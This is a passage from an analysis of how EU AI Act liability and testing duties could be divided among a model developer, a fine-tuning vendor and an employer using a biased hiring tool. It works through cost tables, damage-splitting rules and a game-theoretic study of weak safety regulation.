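To find out who caused a fault, the companies would run the same tests on the original and the modified model. If only V's version marks down older applicants, V is responsible. If D's original does so too, D is responsible, and if both contributed, both may owe the victim the full compensation. Because the comparison requires the original, Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository for unmodified models. A developer that deposited nothing would have to prove that its model was not at fault, although this presumption would need new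 legislation. The repository would be especially useful if D had replaced the model behind its interface, because V could not otherwise run the comparison.

The method is less conclusive when a fault comes from the combination of base model and fine-tuning. Suppose D's original model shows no difference between age groups, but V's version scores older applicants six points lower. By this comparison, V is at fault. But the difference might have been only one point if V had trained a different base model on the same examples, because that model, unlike D's, had not already linked age with outdated skills. To find this out, V would have to repeat its fine-tuning on a second model, which the proposal doesn't require.

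A simpler weakness of the consequence scan is that the company performing it has a reason to find no major risk, because finding one would give it more duties. Documenting the scan helps only if an authority reads some of the documentation.

### Four rules applied to one example

The law could make one company the provider at a time, as Article 25 does. It could place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, or make several companies responsible and divide the cost between them afterwards. Or it could follow Hacker and Holweg and give each company its own testing duty. A small example shows how these rules affect what companies do.

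Suppose a hiring tool will cause expected harm of 100, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. D can spend 20 to correct its model, which removes 50 of the harm. E can spend 15 to check its shortlists, which removes a different 30. V has already done its part. The total cost is what the companies spend plus the harm that remains.

| Who acts | Spending | Remaining harm | Total cost |
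|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Only E | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| Only D | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Both | 35 | 20 | 55 |

Both should act, but only because they remove different harm. If D's correction already prevented most of the cases E's check would otherwise catch, so that the check removed just 10 more, doing both would cost 75 in total and D should act alone. Overlapping responsibility is therefore not a reason for every company to repeat every test.

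Now suppose E has become the sole provider by modifying the tool, and has to pay for all the harm. E will do its own check, which brings the total to 85. It would also pay D up to 50 to correct the model, and D would profit from anything above 20. If they make that deal, both measures happen and the total falls to 55. The single-provider rule can thus produce the best result, but it depends on a contract that E may be too small to negotiate, and E has to be able to verify that D has removed the bias. The help that Article 25 requires is mainly information and access, and doesn't clearly include changing the model.

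Hacker and Holweg draw on an idea from the economics of accidents, found in Guido Calabresi's work of 1970, that the duty should fall on the company that can prevent harm most cheaply. They think this favours duties for developers, because one company can then act at the source instead of a thousand acting downstream. In the example, D removes 2.5 units of harm for each unit it spends and E removes 2, so the duty goes to D and the total is 70. E then doesn't carry out its check, even though the check is worthwhile. The rule produces both measures only if the law applies it to each part of the harm separately, making D responsible for the 50 and E for the 30. To do that, a legislator would have to know the available measures in advance.

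When responsibility overlaps, the outcome depends on how the harm is split between the companies. Suppose each company pays a fixed percentage of whatever harm remains. D's correction costs 20 and saves 50, so D will make it only if D bears more than 40% of the harm. E's check costs 15 and saves 30, so E needs to bear more than half. Both act only if D's share is between 40% and 50%. If a court assigned 60% to D and 40% to E, which might look fair, D would make its correction but E would not check.

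If E's check cost 20 instead of 15, E would have to bear two-thirds of the harm before it acted. D would still have to bear 40%, so no fixed split could get both to act, even though E's check would still be worth doing. A split based on what each company failed to do works better. If D pays for the 50 in harm it could have prevented and E pays for the 30 it could have prevented, each has a reason to act whatever the other does.

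This assumes that injured people claim for the full harm. If they claim for only half of it, both companies would act only if D paid 80% of the claims and E paid all of them, which is impossible. Rejected applicants seldom know why they were rejected, so the share of harm claimed may well be below half. In that case, damages alone are a weak way to get companies to test, however a court divides them.

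Hacker and Holweg's rule leads to both the correction and the check if an authority enforces each company's duty, since both cost less than the harm they prevent. Their compensation rules could undermine this result. In discrimination cases where the original model shows the same bias, those rules would let the customer and the deployer recover everything from the original developer. E would then have no financial reason to spend 15 on its check, unless failing to check carried its own penalty.

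| Rule | Result without further steps | What it takes for both to act |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, here E | E checks: 85 | E pays D for the correction and can verify it |
| Cheapest way to prevent harm | D corrects: 70 | The law looks at each part of the harm separately |
| Overlapping responsibility | 55, 70 or 85, depending on the split | A split between 40% and 50% for D, or one based on what each failed to do |
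| Hacker and Holweg | 55 if an authority enforces both duties | A penalty for E that it can't pass on to D |

On these figures, overlapping duties are better than making a single provider responsible mainly when the companies can't bargain with each other, which is common in AI chains. The example favours giving D and E different tasks and enforcing each one. It doesn't show that they should share every duty equally.

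### When a rule for the fine-tuner lowers safety

The example treats D's behaviour as independent of V's. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when a developer can anticipate the duties of the company that adapts its model. In their game-theoretic model, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then builds some safety into its model, the adapting company adds more, and they share the revenue.

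In a simple example, D and V each earn 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, because customers pay more for a safer one. D's cost is the square of the safety it builds in, and V's is the square of what it adds. Without regulation, each contributes 0.5, because any safety beyond that would cost more than it earned.

| Minimum level of safety | D builds | V adds | Final safety | D's profit | V's profit |
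|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for V's finished product | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for D's model and 1.2 for V's finished product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The minimum of 0.8 makes the product less safe than the 1.0 it reached without regulation. D knows that V must reach 0.8 even if D contributes nothing, so D spends nothing on safety and earns more, while V does all the work. If each company has its own minimum, neither can leave the work to the other, and both end up better off than without regulation.

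A minimum of 1.2 for V alone would also bring the product's safety level to 1.2. D would then build in only about 0.1, just enough to keep V from abandoning the product, and V would make no profit. A strict rule for one company can therefore make the product safe at that company's expense.

Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules for the adapting company alone can backfire in a wide range of settings. The result holds only if the developer would have invested in safety without regulation. If employers won't pay more for a tool that treats rejected applicants fairly, D may have invested nothing in age fairness even without a rule for V, so the rule couldn't make D invest less. The result is more relevant to faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers. It is still a reason to worry about a law that puts most testing duties on V and few on D, which is below the systemic-risk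 threshold.

### Objections to sharing the duties

If every company has to check a tool, each may assume that another has done it. Advocate General Bobek had a similar worry about joint controllers, and the translation engineer in Widder and Nafus's study reasoned in much this way. The danger is greatest when several companies owe the same duty in the same words, and smaller when an authority can ask D for its bias tests, V for its results at different cut-offs and E for its shortlists. The companies can still owe compensation jointly, because a victim is no worse off for having several companies to sue.

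Small employers are a harder case. Suppose a shop with ten staff recruits so rarely that a check costing 15 would prevent harm of only 2, so requiring it would waste 13. Sending the shop's results to V, which can combine them with other customers' figures, would be enough. For small and medium-sized companies that adapt models, Hacker and Holweg propose a lighter route based on consequence scans, codes of conduct and document templates, but would leave the companies' liability unchanged. A lighter route is easier to defend for a small employer than for a small vendor, since a vendor with three staff can sell a biased tool to hundreds of employers.

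Developers of open-weight models object that they can't track a model once others have downloaded it. Teichmann accepts this and would shift the burden to whoever takes up the model, because responsibility should follow control. But whoever gains control of a model doesn't automatically gain knowledge of it. According to the law firm Freshfields, developers of openly licensed models without systemic risk are exempt from the duty to give documentation to companies that build on them. Unless a supplier agreement provides for that information, V is then responsible for a model that D has told it very little about. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses making original developers limit certain modifications, but Orrick warns that a developer with restrictive terms could lose the open-source exemption, which requires a licence that allows modification.

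A developer that loses control of a model after release is still responsible for the precautions it could have taken beforehand. D can test the weights before it publishes them and list the faults it finds. If it later learns of another fault, it can post a warning and a corrected version on the page where people download the model. D can do all this without knowing who its users are or supervising what they build.

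Sharing duties according to influence would also make roles harder to predict. Specialists already disagree about the current rules. Hacker and Holweg think that a company whose HR department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, whereas Schnurr finds a similar case unclear. A consequence scan would add disputes, because assessors may disagree about whether a risk is major. However, Meyers and colleagues argue that fixed roles quickly become outdated as companies reorganise their chains, and would prefer general principles of cooperation with guidance from the AI Office.

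Much of the uncertainty would disappear if duties depended on acts a company knows it has performed, such as training a model, selling a tool under its own name or choosing a cut-off. E could then know it must keep records of its shortlists without first working out whether it is a provider. Courts would still have to decide how much each company pays after harm occurs, as they do when several people cause an accident. The one-third threshold is more predictable, but only because it exempts almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.
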